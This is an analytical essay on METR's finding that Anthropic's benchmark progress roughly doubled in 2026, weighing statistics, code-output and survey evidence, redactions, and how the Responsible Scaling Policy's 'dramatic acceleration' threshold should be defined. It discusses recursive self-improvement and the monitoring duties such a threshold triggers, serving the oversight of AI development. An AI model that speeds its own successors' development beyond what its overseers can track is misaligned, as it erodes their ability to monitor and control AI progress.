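From October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

After also considering other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some members disagreed. Many on the team had expected otherwise. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress depends on growth in compute.

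The 1.9 comes with three different ranges, which are easy to confuse.

| Range | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's judgement of which values would not be surprising, given all its evidence |

Brinsa reports the middle range and adds that, according to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter most for the newest models because those models solve nearly all the easier tasks, so their position on the scale depends on how far apart the hardest tasks are.

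On METR's chart the recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a different spacing of the hard tasks changed the past year's 29 points to 17 or 44, the speedup would be 1.1 or 2.9 times, even though the models' answers would be the same. The usual interval starts at 1.5, so it makes the doubling look more secure than it is.

The speedup would also be smaller if the earlier rate was unusually low, as METR cautions it may have been. If the company's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 would be a speedup of 1.45 times.

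The limitations section, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives two more reasons why the estimate could be too high. Factors other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's research than METR allowed for, and the AECI concentrates on tasks that a computer can check. METR also gives three reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR doesn't quantify these possibilities, so readers can't tell whether they cancel out.

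### A step at Mythos or a new slope

Much of Anthropic's gain came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, named for the apparent size of that gain, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than its usual trend would predict. The basis for this is leaked information that described Mythos as the first of a new tier of models, larger than the Opus tier. If so, the jump could be temporary, and progress would slow towards the old pace once compute returned to its trend. The article also warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would raise its scores compared with Epoch's.

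With public models alone, it is hard to rule out that scores rose at a steady pace, jumped once at Mythos and then continued at the old pace. The three recent unreleased models count against this reading. After a single jump, they should have improved on Mythos at the old rate, but they improved faster. Including them also raised the estimated speedup from the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9 times.

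The unreleased models don't rule out a mixture of a one-time jump and a lasting speed-up. After the report came out, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart in several ways, including one that kept only the largest type of model available at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic did speed up permanently, but only by about 60%, and Mythos's larger size explains some of the remaining acceleration.

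The chart may also have fewer separate data points than it appears to. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. dprkay infers that each shares an underlying model with the public model it matches. If that guess is right, most of the evidence against a single jump comes from the final Model 3 and Model 4, which were both only weeks old when METR finished its work.

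### A surge at one company and the pace of the frontier

Epoch's public index shows no second surge up to June 2026. This does not necessarily contradict METR's result, because METR measured one company's progress, while Epoch measures the best model from any company.

Suppose the leading company scores 150 and gains 14 points a year, while a rival scores 143 and has just begun to gain 28. The rival catches up after six months, at 157. Until then, its doubled pace doesn't affect the frontier. If it keeps the new pace after taking the lead, the frontier gets steeper too.

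The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks something like this happened twice. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, and because OpenAI was in the lead, its trend was nearly the same as the industry's. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in Epoch's public scores. So each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice.

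This suggests a simpler cause than AI doing AI research. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which most people credit for OpenAI's change of pace, reached Anthropic a year later. Coding agents in 2024 weren't good enough for anyone to credit them with that year's speedup, so they aren't obviously needed to explain a similar one at another company.

Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore works only if Anthropic did not greatly scale up this kind of training until later that year. METR saw the compute figures that could test this, but they aren't public.

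### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing estimates of the speedup for months, and the estimates rose through the year. Some appeared in system cards, the documents on tests and risks that companies release with new models.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | "Well short of" a doubling |
| August | Risk Report, public version | Significantly faster, but less than double |
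| August | Risk Report, private version | Just under double, and plausibly more |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times on the AECI |

These estimates don't all use the same baseline. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. Benzinga (2026) describes the August estimate as a comparison with how fast research would be moving without AI. Either estimate could be higher than the other. Anthropic's pace could double with AI contributing only part of the gain if the company also hired well. But if research was getting harder, AI might have to double researchers' output just to keep the pace from falling.

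The two August versions differ in emphasis, with the public one suggesting less acceleration. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

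These decimals matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets duties that apply at a doubling. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring AI development inside the company, by the time it reaches that point. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

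Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks it already has. Besides the doubled pace, the policy requires that AI's part in research plausibly explain the change, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. METR's findings fit the condition about AI well but the condition about pace less clearly, because METR suspects the baseline was unusually slow, which would make it a poor stand-in for the fastest earlier rate.

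### Whether AI caused the speedup

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic was using more of it every year, but the growth rate had not risen enough to explain the results. Rodriguez considers other possible causes, including a hiring spree, a large new supply of data and a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but according to METR they can't explain why it has lasted.

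A lasting speedup does not prove that AI helped, though. The 2024 speedup in Epoch's index had lasted nearly two years by mid-2026, and its most likely causes were changes in training.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI's help alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, and other causes would account for the rest. METR calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

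The interviews Brinsa describes suggest how AI could help. One researcher recalled that programming a single idea could take up to two days, so the staff left some experiments undone. With AI's help, they now test many more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the main cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, even though they had access to evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report.

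### Why the twelvefold figure doesn't help much

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their own work. Employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls. On average, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

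Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned the earlier claims. It defines a fourfold gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and exchanging them for employees who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

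A rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, can be used to check such figures against the benchmarks. He suggests that the speed of AI research rises roughly with the speed of the researchers to the power 0.55, because experiments also need compute, which AI assistance doesn't directly supply. By that rule, a true twelvefold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast. METR's best estimate of the research speedup was about 2, which needs researchers to be only 3.5 times as fast, though a speedup of 3 would not have surprised it. Either the staff greatly overestimated their gains, or the extra work was worth much less than the work they did before.

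Other surveys point to both problems. METR (2026) asked people who use AI at work how it affected their speed and the value of what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February Risk Report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

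### From lines of code to research speed

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried a less subjective approach. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) asked what the increase would imply about research if the new code were as good and concise as the old. He stresses that the conclusion is his own and that some colleagues disagree.

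His simplest model treats research output as a product of two inputs:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

The exponents reflect a guess that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

The answer hardly changes when Kwa uses a more general formula, in which coding can replace other work more or less easily. This formula addresses the objection that extra code is worth little when other work, such as choosing experiments, is the bottleneck. The table works through three cases, each with eight times as much code.

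| Can coding replace other work? | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| To a middling extent | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

In the top row, researchers gain little from more code, so they move most of their time to other work. They must have become enormously faster at coding to produce eight times as much code in the few hours left. In the bottom row, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. The differences in coding time and speed almost cancel out. The result assumes that people divide their time in the way that helps research most, which is doubtful if using AI agents has simply become more fun.

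The bigger weakness is in the data. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times as much useful code, and the increase in researchers' output to 2.1 times. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought AI code might be 1.5 times as long and half of it might have very little value, which would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and 1.6 times as much output. Some of the new code also belongs to products such as Claude Code, which may earn money without advancing research.

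By Greenblatt's rule, these three results imply overall research speedups of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 times. These speedups are compatible with a large contribution from AI, but they don't show that AI alone had doubled the pace by mid-2026. Kwa's figure covers only coding agents and would be higher if it included help with planning or analysis. His central estimate for the increase in researchers' output was about 2.5 times.

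The code figures are more useful for testing the timing. The next table applies the same simple model to each quarter, with no discount for longer or less valuable code.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researchers' output | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
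| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

If AI caused the acceleration from the start, its effect should have been large by October 2025, when the AECI trend changed. Even on these generous assumptions, AI made research only about 1.3 times as fast that quarter. The effect on the models of that time was probably smaller, since developers had begun work on them months earlier with weaker tools. This supports METR's view that something else was important in late 2025, and it is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the change began.

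The same calculation poses a problem for METR's account of what followed. If AI's contribution grew from 1.3 to 1.8 times or more while total progress stayed on one straight line, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate, which would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the line may have been bending upwards all along, but the scores were too few and too noisy to show it. That would fit METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen again.

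### Whether the speedup can feed itself

People worry about this result mainly because better models could speed up the research that produces their successors. A one-time doubling of the pace doesn't show that this will happen. In a July 2026 note for METR on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether this feedback could sustain itself. The answer depends on how much each new AI model speeds up research compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

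Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, and each generation needs 30% more research than the last. If each model makes research 50% faster, the following generations take about 5.2, 4.5 and 3.9 months. If each model makes research only 10% faster, they take about 7.1, 8.4 and 9.9 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but the gaps between models shrink only in the first. METR's doubling is one measurement over one year, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

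METR looked for obstacles that would stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of compute for experiments or of new ideas for training. It found no significant ones, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's staff said AI still helps mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

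Naam gives a reason to doubt that the benchmarks measure the research ability that the feedback depends on. Evaluators can only build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over the messier ones that make up most of a researcher's work. If the widening gap he found between benchmark trends and OpenAI's internal data also exists at Anthropic, the company's models could improve twice as fast on the AECI while getting better at research only a little faster than before. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His argument therefore casts doubt on METR's result but doesn't directly contradict it.

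### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. They had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR kept control of its conclusions, but concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

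Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the post. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

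That is a reasonable ground for hiding training methods. It is less convincing for material that would not help a competitor, such as how the result changes when an analyst leaves out one model. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up, but crossing its own threshold would bring new duties. Because these interests conflict, they don't show which way any bias would run.

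The redactions make the claim about causes the hardest to check. Outsiders can replot the AECI scores, as dprkay did, and argue about jumps and slopes, but they can't examine the 80% estimate in the same way because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its safety policy.

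## The data that would separate a real surge from an artefact

Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence about Anthropic, but better public data would let them test for a surge themselves. They would mainly need results from a fixed set of tasks. Researchers would write a large set of new tasks, give them to every important model since GPT-4 under identical conditions, and repeat the test whenever a company finished a new model. The main analyses so far use data that meet only some of these requirements.

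### What to collect

| Data | Artefact it would rule out | Does anyone collect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models on the same unseen tasks | Contaminated tests, and tests written just before models could pass them | In part, with private test sets |
| The same harness for every model | A better harness that looks like a better model | For a minority of benchmarks |
| Several fixed budgets per task | Higher spending that looks like higher ability | Mostly inside companies |
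| Tasks well beyond today's best models | Unreliable scores for the newest models | Hardly at all above 16 hours of human work |
| Work that a computer can't mark | A surge limited to mathematics and programming | In small trials |
| Completion dates for unreleased models | Release delays that bunch models together | For one company |
| Outcomes outside benchmarks | Test gains that don't carry over to work | In small trials and company records |

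Old models are as important as new ones, and they get harder to test as companies withdraw them, so researchers who want a good baseline in 2028 should run today's models now. They should draw the tasks from a random sample of real jobs, because tasks chosen because current models narrowly fail them will show sudden improvement soon afterwards. A company can see every task that outsiders run on its models, so researchers would have to hold back part of the set for later rounds.

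Ho and colleagues did an initial check of whether developers aim at particular tests. They counted a benchmark as a target if a leading AI company had ever published its own score on it, then compared nine targets with ten other recent benchmarks. Models' estimated abilities were higher on the targets by about two months of progress, but random splits often produced similar gaps. This is evidence against large inflation of scores up to late 2025. An analyst would have to repeat the comparison each year to see whether the gap was growing, because a constant gap raises every score equally and can't create a false surge.

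Fixed harnesses are also rarer than one might assume from the published indices. Epoch ran only five of the benchmarks in that study itself, with a consistent set-up. Most of the others came from outside sources that tested different models with different software. When a model had several results on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favours models tested more often. Epoch lists better like-for-like testing among its next steps. One harness wouldn't be enough, though, since we know from ARC-AGI-3 that a basic one can hide what a new model can do. Testing every model with both a simple harness and a current one would solve this.

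Fixed budgets matter for a similar reason. Suppose a model scores 100 points at $1 per task and 110 at $100, and each year's successor scores 5 points more at either price. If the company publishes the $1 score in the first two years and the $100 score in the third, its results go from 100 to 105 to 120. The yearly gain appears to triple, although it stayed at 5 points at each price. Companies have the information needed to spot this. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic, which includes how much agents spent on sample tasks, but the public can't use those figures.

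Comparing models at different budgets can also show that new models pull ahead only when the budget per task is large. Developers would then have built models that make better use of money, which would be a real gain for a bank or a drug company but not for someone who can spend only a dollar per task.

Tasks with plenty of headroom take a lot of human time to measure, because METR's task lengths rely on people doing the work. Having three people attempt each of 20 tasks that take 160 hours would require 9,600 hours, or about five working years. A good set would have tasks at every level from minutes to months, so that each new model passes some and fails others. Very hard tasks alone wouldn't help. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because almost every model scores near zero on them, and such scores are little help in judging a test's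 difficulty.

Work without clear answers needs human judges. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. He points to differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself lists, including that a computer marks every task, that agents don't have to deal with other agents, and that few tasks punish mistakes. This is a strong objection to reading a time horizon as competence at a job, but a weaker one to using it to measure pace, since these faults could affect old and new models equally. To test whether they do, judges could compare reports or plans by old and new models without knowing which model wrote which. Mixing work from different years would also stop judges from raising their standards as they got used to better work.

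For unreleased models, even the month of completion is too vague for calculating the pace of progress. The Indian Express gives July for Anthropic's Model 2 and September–October for Model 4, so the gap could be anywhere from one to four months. If Model 4 scored 5 points higher than Model 2, those dates would imply a pace of anywhere from 15 to 60 points a year.

Reliable data on outcomes outside benchmarks is the hardest to collect. METR (2026) measured how long open-source programmers took over tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In a later trial, programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, and that interval also included no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers by late 2025, perhaps by much more than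 these estimates, because the people and tasks likely to benefit most tended to drop out of the trial.

These trials suggest that AI became more useful to programmers during 2025, but they can't show that the improvement accelerated, because that would take at least three measurements and there are only two. Time per task is also becoming a poor measure. METR's February progress report (2026) notes that many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once. Someone who finishes four one-hour tasks in 90 minutes has saved a lot of time, even if no single task took less than an hour. METR is looking into automated analysis of the agents' records as an alternative.

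### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Same tasks, harness and budget | The year after the apparent surge | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | Equal gains every year | New models stay on the old line | Reports of a surge follow new products or wider access |
| Level jump | One large gain between neighbouring models | New models run parallel to the old line, but above it | The jump remains at every budget |
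| Slope change | Larger yearly gains from some date onwards | The lead over the old line keeps growing | Error rates fall faster on both easy and hard tasks |
| Scoring artefact | Steady gains when markers give partial credit | Other tests jump at other times | Short tasks jump earlier than long ones |
| Higher spending | Steady gains at each fixed budget | The surge lasts only while spending per task keeps growing | The best score costs more every year |

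Only data from later models can distinguish a one-time jump in capability from a faster rate of progress. As Todd pointed out, Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point. Further analysis of that model alone could not have shown whether the faster pace would last.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A new model may be better at every price and also cost more to run, or progress may jump once and then continue a little faster than before. An analyst should therefore estimate how much of the gain disappears under each condition rather than choose a single explanation from the table. If a 12-point gain shrinks to 8 points at the old budget and then to 7 on unseen tasks, changes in the models still have to explain the remaining 7 points.

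### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they knew exactly when progress sped up. In their example set-up, 600 models appear over ten years, and each takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Ability rises in a straight line until a set date, then at a multiple of the old rate, while the benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. The researchers add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 of their units, roughly 1.2 points on the ECI scale, and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.

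A program then estimates abilities from the scores alone, fits two lines that meet at the best breakpoint, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is steeper than the first by a set factor. The detection time of two to three months for a doubling assumes moderate noise and a speedup in every model. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection took 27% less time when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

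Oddly, the size of the speedup hardly affected how long it took to detect, and a fourfold speedup took slightly less time than an eightfold one. One possible reason is that models improving very fast soon score above 95% on benchmarks that are still improving at the old pace, and those scores drop out of the data. The timings could also be rough. The paper's appendix lists different speedup factors from the main text, so anyone repeating the work should check the published code.

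In histories without a speedup, the false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI describes the method as able to "reliably detect" a doubling but doesn't mention the false alarms.

Suppose the rate of progress really doubles in 10 out of 100 periods, and the program detects all ten. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, it would also flag about 34 of the other 90 periods, so only 23% of its alarms would be correct. Even at the lowest rate of 14%, more than half of its alarms would be false. On the real scores, the program found the 1.95-fold speedup of 2024, just below the twofold threshold for an alarm.

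The simulation also has far more data than most disputes about recent progress. At 60 models a year, 15 come out in three months. A single company might finish three. The standard error of a slope shows what this does to the estimate:

standard error = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here σ is the typical random error in one model's score, tᵢ is each model's date in years, and t̄ is the average date. If three models are evenly spaced over three months, their dates are 0, 0.125 and 0.25, which differ from the average by −0.125, 0 and 0.125. The squares of these differences add up to 0.03125, whose square root is about 0.177. With a σ of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5 divided by 0.177, or about 8.5 points a year.

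The next table gives the result for other cases. The last column shows where 95% of estimates would fall if the true pace were 30 points a year.

| Models | Period | Standard error (points a year) | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 8.5 | 13 to 47 |
| 5 | 3 months | 7.6 | 15 to 45 |
| 3 | 6 months | 4.2 | 22 to 38 |
| 5 | 6 months | 3.8 | 23 to 37 |
| 9 | 12 months | 1.5 | 27 to 33 |

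Suppose progress has doubled from 15 points a year to 30. With three models in three months, the 15-point difference is 1.8 standard errors, and an analyst who requires 95% confidence will miss the doubling more than half the time. With five models over six months, the difference is four standard errors, and the analyst will miss it about 2% of the time. Waiting helps more than adding models, because spreading three models over six months halves the standard error, while adding two models in the same three months barely reduces it.

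These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the old pace and σ were known. If an analyst has to estimate σ from the same three points, the 95% interval around a slope of 30 runs from about −78 to 138, which is too wide to be useful. With five points over six months, it runs from 18 to 42, which just excludes the old pace.

Correlated errors distort the slope when they change over time. An error that raises every score by 3 points leaves the slope unchanged. But if the newest models' scores depend more and more on one benchmark whose difficulty was misestimated, the error might grow from 0 to 3 points over six months. That adds 6 points a year to the slope, and scoring more models the same way won't remove it. Several models built on the same underlying model also share whatever put it above or below the trend, so five releases may contain little more information than three.

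Selecting only record-setters introduces another bias, because a model is more likely to set a record when its error happens to be positive. If two equally good models come out in a quarter, with independent errors of 1.5 points, the higher score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. With eight, the highest will be about 2.1 points too high. If companies went from two releases a quarter to eight over half a year, luck alone would make the frontier appear to rise about 2.6 points a year faster. The formula doesn't allow for this. The version of Epoch AI's curve comparison that used main numbered releases partly guards against this bias.

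### Deciding in advance what counts

Because a surge can appear by accident in so many ways, analysts should publish three choices before they see the new scores: the earlier period they will compare against, the measure, and the result that would count as an acceleration.

The earlier period should include both slow and fast stretches, and analysts shouldn't choose its start date to match the release of a famous model. The new period also needs a start date that doesn't depend on the scores. If an analyst starts it where the line seems to get steeper, ordinary noise will often explain the steeper slope.

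Fixing the measure means listing the benchmarks, their weights, the harness and the budget. Even splitting one benchmark in two matters, because Ho and colleagues' method then gives the same questions twice the weight. When the researchers dropped random benchmarks 100 times, 95% of the estimated yearly rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. An analyst who used a selection from the low end of that range for the old period and one from the high end for the new period could therefore report a speedup of about 1.5 times even if the rate of progress had not changed.

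The rule needs a margin of error and a timetable. For example, researchers might review the data every six months and announce a doubling only if the central estimate is at least twice the old pace and the lower end of the interval is above 1.5 times the old pace. They should also be able to report that the result is undecided. Checking every month until a doubling appears would make a false alarm more likely. Twelve independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 46% chance of at least one. Monthly checks of a growing dataset overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

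A company worried about danger might reasonably accept more false alarms than a historian would, so it could use a loose rule to start an investigation and a strict one to decide what happened. The rules should also cover missing data. METR found that Anthropic's February Risk Report had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer, which can matter in a small survey. METR also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

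Written forecasts also help because they make it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate of about twofold is more informative because some well-placed people had predicted less.

### What Anthropic's threshold leaves open

The threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, needs such a rule. In Cotra's summary, overall progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the change. Nearly every part of that definition requires a further decision.

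The word "sustained" is a good example. Suppose a company's index rose by 5, 9, 8, 6 and 7 points in the five half-years before AI contributed much.

| Shortest period that counts as sustained | Fastest earlier rate | Rate needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 18 points a year | 36 points a year |
| One year | 17 points a year | 34 points a year |
| Two years | 15 points a year | 30 points a year |

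A recent rate of 32 points a year would cross the threshold under the last definition but not the other two. The company would also have to say when AI began to contribute "much". A later date could add faster years to the baseline and raise the threshold.

A claim that "overall progress" increased "at least twofold" needs a named measure, because otherwise the person making it could choose among several afterwards. At Anthropic in 2026, the increase was eightfold in code per person, twelvefold in staff's opinion of their own productivity and 1.9-fold in benchmark progress. Kwa calculated that, if the new code was as good and concise as the old, the eightfold increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

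An estimate should also state its baseline. Anthropic's August estimate, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), compared the present with an imagined present without AI, whereas Cotra's summary describes a comparison with the past. The imagined present is much harder to measure, because nobody can run the company for a year without its AI tools. But a comparison with the past mixes AI's effect with changes in staff, compute and ideas, which is presumably why the policy has a separate condition about AI's contribution.

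A rule should also specify the cutoff date of its data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, and says such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models after that date. If scores are rising by 30 points a year, a report three months out of date would miss 7 or 8 points of that rise.

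If McCandlish's promised analysis includes the measure, the earlier period and the margin of error, outsiders can apply the same rule to Anthropic's next models, and they will notice if the company changes it.
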